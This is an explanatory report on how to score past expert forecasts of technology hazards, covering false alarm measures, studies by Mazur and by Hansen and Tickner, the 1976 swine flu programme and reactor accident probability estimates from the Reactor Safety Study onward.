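# False alarms and missed alarms in past forecasts of technology hazards

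## How a hazard forecast is scored

A hazard forecast is a dated, attributable statement by experts about what harm a technology will or may do, how likely that harm is, or how large it would be. Experts have made such forecasts about nuclear reactors, gene splicing, supersonic aircraft and computer networks, and enough years have passed to compare many of them with what happened. Some experts warned of harm that never came, and others gave reassurance before an accident. How often each error occurs matters to AI developers and regulators, who now have to choose capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Setting a threshold too low wastes money and time on a danger that does not exist, and setting it too high fails to prevent the harm.

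Most of the tools for scoring forecasts come from meteorology, where forecasters make thousands of predictions and learn the outcome within days. Forecasts about technology are rarer and take decades to check, so the tools need some adapting.

### Warnings and outcomes

In the simplest case, experts either warn of a harm or do not, and the harm is either real or not, which gives four combinations. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, calls them hit, miss, false alarm and correct negative in its guide to checking forecasts. For technologies, "missed alarm" and "correct reassurance" are plainer names for the miss and the correct negative. A missed alarm is a harm that occurred after experts had denied, overlooked or greatly underestimated it. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that did not occur and would not have occurred even without precautions, or that was far smaller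 than forecast.

Suppose that experts assess 40 technologies and that 10 of them are in fact hazardous. The numbers are invented:

| | Hazard was real | No real hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warned | 7 hits | 6 false alarms | 13 |
| Experts did not warn | 3 missed alarms | 24 correct reassurances | 27 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Three error rates follow from the table:

- Miss rate = missed alarms ÷ (hits + missed alarms) = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%
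- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct reassurances) = 6 ÷ 30 = 20%
- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits) = 6 ÷ 13 = 46%

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless technologies that drew a warning, while the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were mistaken. Someone who thinks experts are alarmist could correctly quote 46%, and someone who trusts them could correctly quote 20%. Even specialists confuse the two measures. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a group of meteorologists' correction to their own earlier article, surveyed 26 papers in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

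The ratio also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the hazard is real. Keep the experts exactly as skilled as before, with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%, but let only 10 technologies in 400 be hazardous. They still score 7 hits, but they now raise 78 false alarms among the 390 harmless technologies, and the false alarm ratio climbs to 92%. In general, with miss rate *m*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

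false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*]

So a long list of mistaken warnings may mean only that real hazards are rare.

Overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is an even worse guide to rare harms. In 1884 the American meteorologist John Finley reported tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of the time. According to DTC, a US centre for testing weather models, his peers pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Of Finley's 100 tornado predictions, 72 were wrong, and he missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. His false alarm rate was still under 3% because there were so many quiet days.

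Forecasts given as probabilities are harder to fit into the table. An expert who gives a harm a 10% chance has not made a mistake if the harm doesn't occur. If ten such forecasts are sound, about one of the ten harms should occur, so counting all ten as warnings would give a false alarm ratio of about 90% even though the forecaster made no error. The table therefore needs a threshold probability above which a forecast counts as a warning. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

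### Numbers and ranges

Experts often forecast an amount, such as deaths per year. The natural score is then the ratio of forecast harm to observed harm. A forecast of 600 deaths against 200 actual deaths has a ratio of 3 and is an overshoot, while a ratio below 1 is an undershoot. (Some authors divide the other way: in *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015) a value below 1 means that the forecast was too high.)

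An ordinary average of forecast-to-outcome ratios can be misleading. A fourfold overshoot and a fourfold undershoot have ratios of 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1 and wrongly suggest a tendency to exaggerate. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to a ratio gives 1, which is the sensible answer. Logarithms also make the penalties for the two kinds of error more equal. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* found that, for European Covid-19 forecasts, scores based on plain case numbers penalized overshooting a peak more than missing the next upswing, and that the gap was smaller on a logarithmic scale.

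Chang and Hanna (2004), in *Air quality model performance evaluation*, suggest that a good air pollution model should scatter around the observations by less than about a factor of two. By the same convention, a forecast of a technology hazard can be considered about right if it falls between half and twice the observed harm. This convention breaks down for rare accidents. If the true accident rate implies two accidents over some period, there is about a one in seven chance that none will occur, and the ratio of forecast to observed accidents is then undefined. For small counts, the better test is whether the observed number was plausible under the forecast.

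Ranges cause more trouble than single numbers because readers tend to remember the upper end. Suppose experts forecast between 100 and 1,000 deaths and 150 people die. The outcome is within the range, but the forecast looks like a nearly sevenfold overestimate when measured from the top and a nearly fourfold one when measured from the midpoint, though the experts forecast neither number. Scoring has to use the whole range rather than a single point in it. It also has to penalize wide ranges, or forecasters could always be right by giving a range wide enough to cover any outcome.

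Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a standard formula that does both. Take a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and call the outcome *y*:

- if *y* falls inside the range, score = *u* − *l*
- if *y* falls below it, score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *y*)
- if *y* falls above it, score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*y* − *u*)

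Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each death above or below the range adds ten points. A range of 100 to 1,000 scores 900 if 150 people die and 2,900 if 1,200 die. A much wider range of 0 to 10,000 scores 10,000 in both cases. The formula also has separate penalties for forecasting too many deaths and too few.

This score requires α, but older hazard forecasts seldom state how much confidence a range carries, so they need a cruder rule. A range that contains the outcome counts as about right, with its width noted. If the range misses, the error is the ratio between the outcome and the nearer end of the range. For example, if only 20 people had died, the forecast of 100 to 1,000 deaths would have been too high by a factor of at least five.

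### When precautions change the outcome

People usually warn of a harm hoping to prevent it, so a warning that succeeds can look like a false alarm. A treated forecast is one that led to precautions large enough to change the outcome it is scored against. Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug are a familiar example, because programmers spent years repairing it before the date arrived.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a stylised epidemic to show that when a forecast affects the outcome, even a forecaster who understands everything can be unable to give a correct probability. In the example, the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds one half. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast of 90%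 therefore leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a forecast of 10% leads to no distancing and an outbreak, and no forecast from 0 to 100% matches the actual chance of an outbreak.

A conditional forecast avoids this problem by predicting a large outbreak without distancing and none with it. In the example, both predictions are correct whatever the government does, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's decision. But events can test only one of them. Most hazard forecasts concern what will happen if nobody acts, so once somebody acts, nobody can observe whether the forecast was right. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same difficulty in prediction markets, where a confident price can make a candidate's supporters complacent: separating an ordinary error from the forecast's own influence "requires a counterfactual that does not exist in observational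 data".

Excluding forecasts that led to preventive action can still leave a misleading score. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers test formulas that predict a patient's risk without treatment. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of such tests in which some patients had received an effective treatment. Because treatment prevents some illness, a sound formula appears to exaggerate the risk. Excluding the treated patients corrects the test only if doctors chose whom to treat at random. In practice doctors treat the patients at highest risk, so the remaining patients provide little evidence of how well the formula works for people in danger.

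Leaving out forecasts that prompted precautions would probably bias a record of technology hazards in the same way. Governments have most reason to act on the gravest warnings, so mostly mild ones would remain. It is better to keep the forecasts that prompted precautions and mark them. If the harm does not occur after serious precautions, the forecast counts as a false alarm only if separate evidence, such as evidence from places that took few precautions, indicates that the harm would not have occurred anyway. Otherwise the forecast cannot be scored, and a worldwide ban may leave no such places to compare. If the harm exceeds the forecast despite precautions, the forecast was too low, because effective precautions can only make a forecast look too high.

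### Missing reassurances and vague claims

The false alarm rate is hard to calculate in practice because its denominator includes correct reassurances, and experts who see no danger in a new product rarely publish a report saying so.

Glahn (2005), of the US National Weather Service, noted that the two-by-two table for tornado warnings is incomplete because nobody knows how many times forecasters rightly gave no warning. The number must be large, but it depends on what counts as one occasion. Glahn describes one researcher who assumed a new forecast every ten minutes whenever radar showed storm clouds above 40,000 feet, and others who divided the map into a grid and counted each hour separately. A count of correct reassurances about technologies depends at least as much on what counts as one technology. If only 4 of the 24 correct reassurances in the invented table had been recorded, the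 false alarm rate would be 60% instead of 20%. Adding 100 more harmless gadgets to the list would bring it below 5%. The false alarm ratio would stay at 46% in both cases because it leaves out correct reassurances, so historical studies can calculate the ratio more often than the rate.

Glahn also observes that people search harder for a tornado where they expected one. The same probably holds for chemicals and software. Researchers look for harms that experts warned of, but harms that nobody foresaw can go unnoticed for years, which makes the miss rate look lower than it is.

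Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to score, because a vague claim can fit almost any outcome. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead and found little. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives good and bad examples. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check because it did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Forecasts without probabilities are also hard to score. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the forecaster was perfectly calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Warnings that a technology "could" cause a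 disaster are the extreme case, since no outcome contradicts them.

### The scoring sheet and the choice of cases

Each forecast gets the same sheet. The example is again invented.

| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who made the forecast, and when | A government panel of toxicologists, 1980 |
| Harm | What would happen, and how much of it | 200 to 400 deaths a year from a solvent |
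| Probability | The number or the word that the experts used | "Likely" |
| Deadline | When the harm should have appeared | 1995 |
| Action | Precautions that followed the forecast | A ban on most uses in 1988 |
| Outcome | What happened | About 60 deaths a year |
| Verdict | Overshot, undershot, about right or cannot be scored, with a mark on treated forecasts | Cannot be scored (treated) |

Without the ban, the forecast would have been scored as an overshoot by a factor of at least 3.3. False alarms count as "overshot" and missed alarms as "undershot". Hits and correct reassurances count as "about right", provided any numbers they included were roughly accurate.

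Each forecast is scored separately, because forecasts about one technology can include both a false alarm and a missed alarm, and a combined verdict would let the two errors cancel out. If the same panel had declared the solvent harmless to groundwater and the solvent had later poisoned wells, that statement would get its own sheet and count as a missed alarm.

Choosing which forecasts to score takes as much care as scoring them. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing failures. Looking only at disasters is a less obvious form of the same mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared two imaginary forecasters over 10,000 simulated events. One made the best possible use of the available information. The other, called the extremist,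 added a large constant to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all events, the extremist's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. Over the most extreme 5% of events, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Anyone who judges forecasters only after catastrophes will therefore reward those who always predict catastrophe, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the same practice in recent comparisons of AI weather models.

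Cases should therefore be chosen by what experts said beforehand. A forecast qualifies if it came from people with recognised expertise, if it predicted or denied a harm, and if we can now observe whether the harm occurred. The seven cases here are nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle (treated as one case), recombinant DNA, ozone loss, the reports of the US Office of Technology Assessment, computer security, the year 2000 bug, and AI. They are not a random sample, because all were prominent enough to leave a written record, which favours technologies that people argued about over those that everyone accepted or ignored. The share of these forecasts that overstated the harm is therefore not an estimate of how often experts in general overstate harms.

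## Two published counts of true and false technology warnings

Two research projects have checked past warnings against later science. The American sociologist Allan Mazur judged 13 of 31 warnings false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who study chemical and environmental policy, accepted only 4 of 88 alleged false alarms as genuine. The results differ mostly because the projects used different counting rules.

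### Mazur's 31 warnings

*True Warnings and False Alarms* (Mazur 2010, first published in 2004) takes its cases from *Technology and Social Shock*, a 1977 casebook by Edward Lawless and his team about episodes of public alarm over technology. Lawless's team began with more than 200 episodes that had made the popular news since the Second World War and wrote up 45 in detail. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rule in picking them, and they left out transport accidents, industrial fires and most workplace hazards. Mazur dropped the cases that involved no serious threat to health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine, which left 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971. Their subjects include thalidomide, DDT, asbestos, fluoridated water, defective televisions and injuries on synthetic turf.

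For each warning, Mazur asked whether the hazard was real given present knowledge, not whether the warning was sensible at the time. Asking about the hazard instead of the eventual harm also avoids much of the trouble with treated forecasts, because a drug can prove dangerous even if regulators withdraw it in time. Mazur accepted the recent positions of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences rather than judging the toxicology himself. He did so even where some experts dissented, since with enough searching "one can find experts to defend virtually every one of the Lawless warnings". Where the evidence was inconclusive, he followed the regulators. For example, nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do harm, but regulators agree that people should avoid needless exposure, so Mazur counted the early warnings about X-rays as valid. This rule allowed him to classify every case,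 but it meant counting some warnings about unproven hazards as valid.

*Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur 2001) applies the approach to a single case. When US health agencies endorsed adding fluoride to drinking water in 1950 and 1951, citizen groups in Wisconsin objected that fluoride was a rat poison. Mazur relied mainly on a 1993 review by the National Research Council, whose panel found no credible evidence of a link with cancer after more than 50 epidemiological studies. The results on hip fractures were inconsistent, and the only clear effect at recommended levels was mottled teeth. Yet Mazur calls the agencies "reckless" for promoting fluoridation so early. They had only crude comparisons between towns and examinations of children exposed for three or four years, so the people who raised the alarm had better reason to worry than the later evidence suggests.

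According to a review of the book in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, Mazur found 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones in the whole set, a false alarm ratio of 42%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 59%. The interval assumes that the 31 cases were drawn at random from all warnings, but all of them had already alarmed the public. The casebook covers only alarms, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate or a miss rate.

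Mazur mainly wanted to know whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. The clearest clue was the source of the first news report. Warnings that reached journalists from scientists doing conventional research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Isolated warnings were also true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. Hype, meaning unusual efforts by sources or journalists to increase coverage, did not help distinguish true warnings from false ones, although Mazur had expected it to be a sign of false alarms.

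These patterns come from 31 cases, and the first may partly result from Mazur's method. He relied on authoritative scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and such bodies probably favor warnings that began in orthodox science. There are also exceptions. The warning that DDT harmed wildlife was sound, but Rachel Carson, who brought it to the public in *Silent Spring* (1962), was writing as a journalist outside any research institution. The warning was not isolated either, since her readers, according to *Resources*, remembered a true alarm over thalidomide and a false one over weedkiller on cranberries.

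### Hansen and Tickner's 88 accusations

The EU's European Environment Agency has published two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, published in 2001, contains only missed alarms, including asbestos and BSE ("mad cow disease"). Its editors invited industry representatives to send examples of the opposite error, needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. The second volume, published in 2013, includes a chapter meant to fill this gap, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. The chapter builds on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

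The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from a few books. One source for 28 of the 88 was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a casebook from the American Council on Science and Health, a US group that disputes health scares. They then checked each accusation against current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then national agencies, then journal articles.

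A case had to meet two conditions to count as a genuine "regulatory false positive". First, authorities had to have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a labelling rule. Funding more research did not count. Second, later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. "High confidence" comes from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it starts at 67%.

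Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner sorted the other 84 into five kinds of "mistaken" false positive:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard, the exposure or the evidence is in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but no authority acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
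| Too narrow a definition of risk | The accusation ignores other risks of the same activity | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Action against one risk can create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Accepted false positive | The case meets both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

The first condition excludes even the MMR case, which would ordinarily be called a harmful false alarm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for the finding, but British vaccination rates fell in the meantime. The case is excluded because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine.

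### The swine flu programme of 1976

Of the four accepted cases, only swine flu led to deaths. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu strain similar to the virus of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people worldwide.

US health officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains typically caused a few cases at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. Under one theory, major epidemics arrived every 11 years, and the last three had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Under another, virulent strains returned after 60 or 70 years, which roughly fitted the gap since 1918. A major epidemic had also followed every previous new strain.

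In March the vaccine committee of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met to plan for the next season. Most members wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this. By some accounts David Sencer, the CDC's director, talked it over with a few members during a break and rejected it, because people could die while the vaccine was on its way to them. In 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks began.

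The plan would cost about $135 million. The 1957 epidemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion, and the 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. Leaving side effects aside, a vaccine that could entirely prevent an epidemic like that of 1968 would have been worth buying if the probability of such an epidemic was above about 3.5%.

President Gerald Ford met leading flu and public health experts on 24 March, and they voted unanimously to go ahead, though several of the scientists felt he had already made up his mind. Ford said later, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." However, British researchers who gave the virus to six volunteers saw only minor symptoms in four of them and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. An American study on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. The programme's scientists reportedly knew of the British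 result, but they carried on.

About 40 million of the 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the CDC suspended the programme in December. By then the agency had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed the disorder, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, there would be 200 to 400 cases among 40 million vaccinated people, and fewer than 40 among the same number of unvaccinated people.

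The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. With legal and administrative costs included, the lawsuits probably cost as much as the federal programme. The programme's benefits included a national disease surveillance system and new research on Guillain-Barré syndrome.

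Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating a fifth of Americans cannot explain its absence from other countries, so the forecast can be counted as a false alarm despite the precautions. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. Still, stockpiling the vaccine would have prevented nearly all the injuries, and officials dismissed that option without an open debate.

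### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

The other three accepted cases did less harm. In 1977 US authorities required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research indicated that the way it causes cancer in rats does not apply to humans, and the authorities eventually removed the requirement. Nobody could have known this in 1977, and the rat test was a reasonable basis for a label because it had identified other carcinogens.

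Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed irradiated canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food. In 1981 the WHO concluded that food treated with doses below 10 kilograys was safe. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 toxicological studies and judged that only five were sound enough to support a conclusion of safety on their own. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and later fruit, vegetables, meat and eggs. Hansen and Tickner limit their verdict to consumers' health because they found no similar evidence about the safety of workers at irradiation plants.

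In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return and destroy much of the harvest, so it decided on extra planting to compensate. The blight returned, but the forecast overestimated the damage, which was far less than the year before, probably because of the weather.

Only two of the four accepted cases, saccharin and irradiation, concern technologies and are therefore relevant to forecasts about new technology. The other two concern a virus and a plant disease. The measures against them were a vaccination campaign and a planting decision, neither of which restricted a product.

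### Why the two counts differ

Seven of the 88 accusations cite Mazur's book, and Hansen and Tickner accept none of them. They class chemical Mace and laundry detergents as unregulated alarms, a detergent ingredient called NTA as a trade-off, and pollution from taconite mining as a case of too narrow a definition. They leave the cranberry scare of 1959 undecided. They say the risk was real only for the last two, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG. So they reject most of the seven accusations without having to show that the original warning was right.

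Another difference is that Lawless collected alarms, while Hansen and Tickner collected complaints that alarms had been false. A warning that everyone now accepts, such as the one about thalidomide, is unlikely to appear on Hansen and Tickner's list. Their 4 in 88 is therefore the share of accusations of needless regulation that survived a strict test, not a false alarm ratio. Another 28 of the 88 cases were real risks, so nearly a third of the accusations were themselves mistaken.

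The case table allows a rough recount under looser rules:

| Rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's rule, all cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Count only accepted false positives and real risks | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Add unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Also add "too narrow" cases as false | 22 | 50 | 44% |
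| Also add undecided cases, if all prove real | 22 | 82 | 27% |
| Also add undecided cases, if all prove false | 54 | 82 | 66% |

Dropping the requirement that a government acted has the largest effect, raising the share of false alarms from 13% to 35%. This overcounts somewhat, because an unregulated alarm can still be true. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device on the unregulated list, injured its users. The figures under the looser criteria are close to Mazur's 42%, but the agreement means little. A list of disputed warnings should contain more false ones than a list of all warnings, so even the recounted shares probably overstate how often warnings in general are wrong.

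### The dispute over definitions

In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original article, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count but objected to how the researchers identified real risks. Cox argued that they labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

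The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, made a related complaint in an article on Cambridge Network. It called the 67% confidence rule a subjective judgement by the researchers and objected that genetically modified crops and power lines counted as undecided. (It also put the MMR vaccine in that group, which is an error.)

Hansen and Tickner defend their high standard by arguing that regulators often want similarly strong evidence before they restrict a product. A lack of evidence of harm is weak proof of safety, particularly for diseases that take decades to develop, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the 88 cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. They also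 suggest that some companies routinely recruit experts to deny risks, which would produce many mistaken accusations of false alarm.

The test reasonably demands strong proof of safety, but it doesn't demand equally strong proof of harm. It requires 67% confidence to call a warning a "false positive", but only a hazard and some exposure, with no stated level of confidence, to call it a "real risk". The test also ignores the size of the harm, so a warning could exaggerate the damage many times over and still count as correct. Acid rain, for example, counts as a real risk because it damaged some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although a 1996 federal assessment found no known harm to most forests.

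The review also cannot support its broadest conclusion, that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". The researchers never searched for missed alarms by the method they used for false alarms, and the editors of the 2001 volume had chosen their cases because they were missed alarms.

### Undecided cases since the review

Mobile phones are the best known of the 32 undecided cases. The reviews available to Hansen and Tickner mostly found that phones were probably harmless when used for less than ten years. There was little evidence on longer use, but some small studies had found slightly more brain tumours among long-term users.

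The human evidence is now much stronger. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues published a systematic review for the WHO of 63 studies of radio waves and cancer. They concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer, and they found no increase among people who had used phones for ten years or more. However, a companion review of animal experiments in 2025 found strong evidence of more brain and heart tumours in exposed male rats. As with saccharin, tumours in rats may not carry over to people, and the human studies are a more direct test. The warning about brain cancer now looks like a false alarm, though a few doubts remain. It would become a fifth accepted case only if a regulator had restricted phones because of it. Otherwise it would move to the unregulated alarms.

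Hansen and Tickner list BSE and its human form, variant CJD, as undecided, although the first volume in the same series had treated BSE as a missed alarm. The disease killed people, but the Cambridge Network article notes that it killed far fewer than some credible projections had suggested. If each forecast is scored separately, the early reassurances about beef were missed alarms and the highest projections of deaths were overestimates.

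## Accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

Neither published count tests experts' estimates of how likely a harm was. But engineers have estimated the probability of a reactor accident and of losing a Space Shuttle, and those estimates can be compared with the accidents that have happened since.

The usual measure for reactors is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the uranium fuel in the core. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Older studies use the slightly narrower term "core melt".

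### From component failures to an accident probability

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had little besides expert opinion for estimating the risk of reactor accidents. The experts put the chance of a worst-case accident, which could kill 3,400 people, at around one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. By 1978 large commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, but that record ruled out only core-melt rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year.

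Engineers calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts, using diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows it forward, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The probabilities of rare faults roughly add up when any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and multiply when several must happen together.

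In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two backup pumps can cool the core alone, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, so a burst pipe followed by the failure of both pumps melts the core once in 10 million reactor-years. A full analysis adds up the probabilities of thousands of such sequences.

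The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one in ten pump failures has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a maintenance mistake made on both. Both pumps then fail together about once in 900 attempts, and the accident becomes about 11 times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first full calculation of this kind for commercial reactors. It came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC that year. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 they expected to be running in the United States by about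 1980.

Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and wrote that the rate would "almost certainly not exceed" 3 per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one per 3,300. In a summary for the public, the team compared reactors with other dangers and wrote that, with 100 reactors operating, a reactor accident was as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study an honest effort and its method sound. They could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study exaggerated the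 risk in some ways, such as by ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, and probably understated it in others, including its treatment of failures with a common cause.

The sharpest example from Lewis and colleagues concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Rasmussen's team had no data to choose between these models, so they took the geometric mean of the two estimates, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as high.

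### Three Mile Island

The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use such calculations cautiously. Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity got out.

Later accounts disagree about how well the study anticipated this. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the NRC, credits the study with foreseeing small leaks and operator error. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US campaign group, objects that reactor risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they actually do.

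The original NRC study largely supports the NRC's history on small leaks and human error. Rasmussen's team included two sizes of small leak among the dominant accident sequences for pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. They found that human errors dominated the failure probabilities of some safety systems, and that errors, testing and maintenance mattered in roughly half of them. The team had identified the right kinds of failure, but they admitted that data on human error were sparse and that they had relied partly on judgement.

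The NRC had made less use of these findings. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC gave too little priority in its research and regulation to small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down).

If the rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt within the first 300 reactor-years was 1.5%, or 9% at the study's upper bound. But a count that stops just after an accident exaggerates the rate, so the longer record is a fairer test of the estimate.

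### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) counted three to five core damage events in the first 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. The accidents were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. The count is five if each Fukushima reactor is counted separately. It excludes partial melting of fuel in some early experimental and gas-cooled reactors. Since 2011, about 400 reactors have operated without another core damage accident, which brings the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

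If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the expected number in *N* reactor-years is μ = *rN*, and the chance of at least three is

1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2)

At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000, μ is 1 and the chance is 8%. The table does the same for other rates:

| Forecast rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
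|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 in 10,000 (the study's upper bound) | 6 | 94% | 71% |

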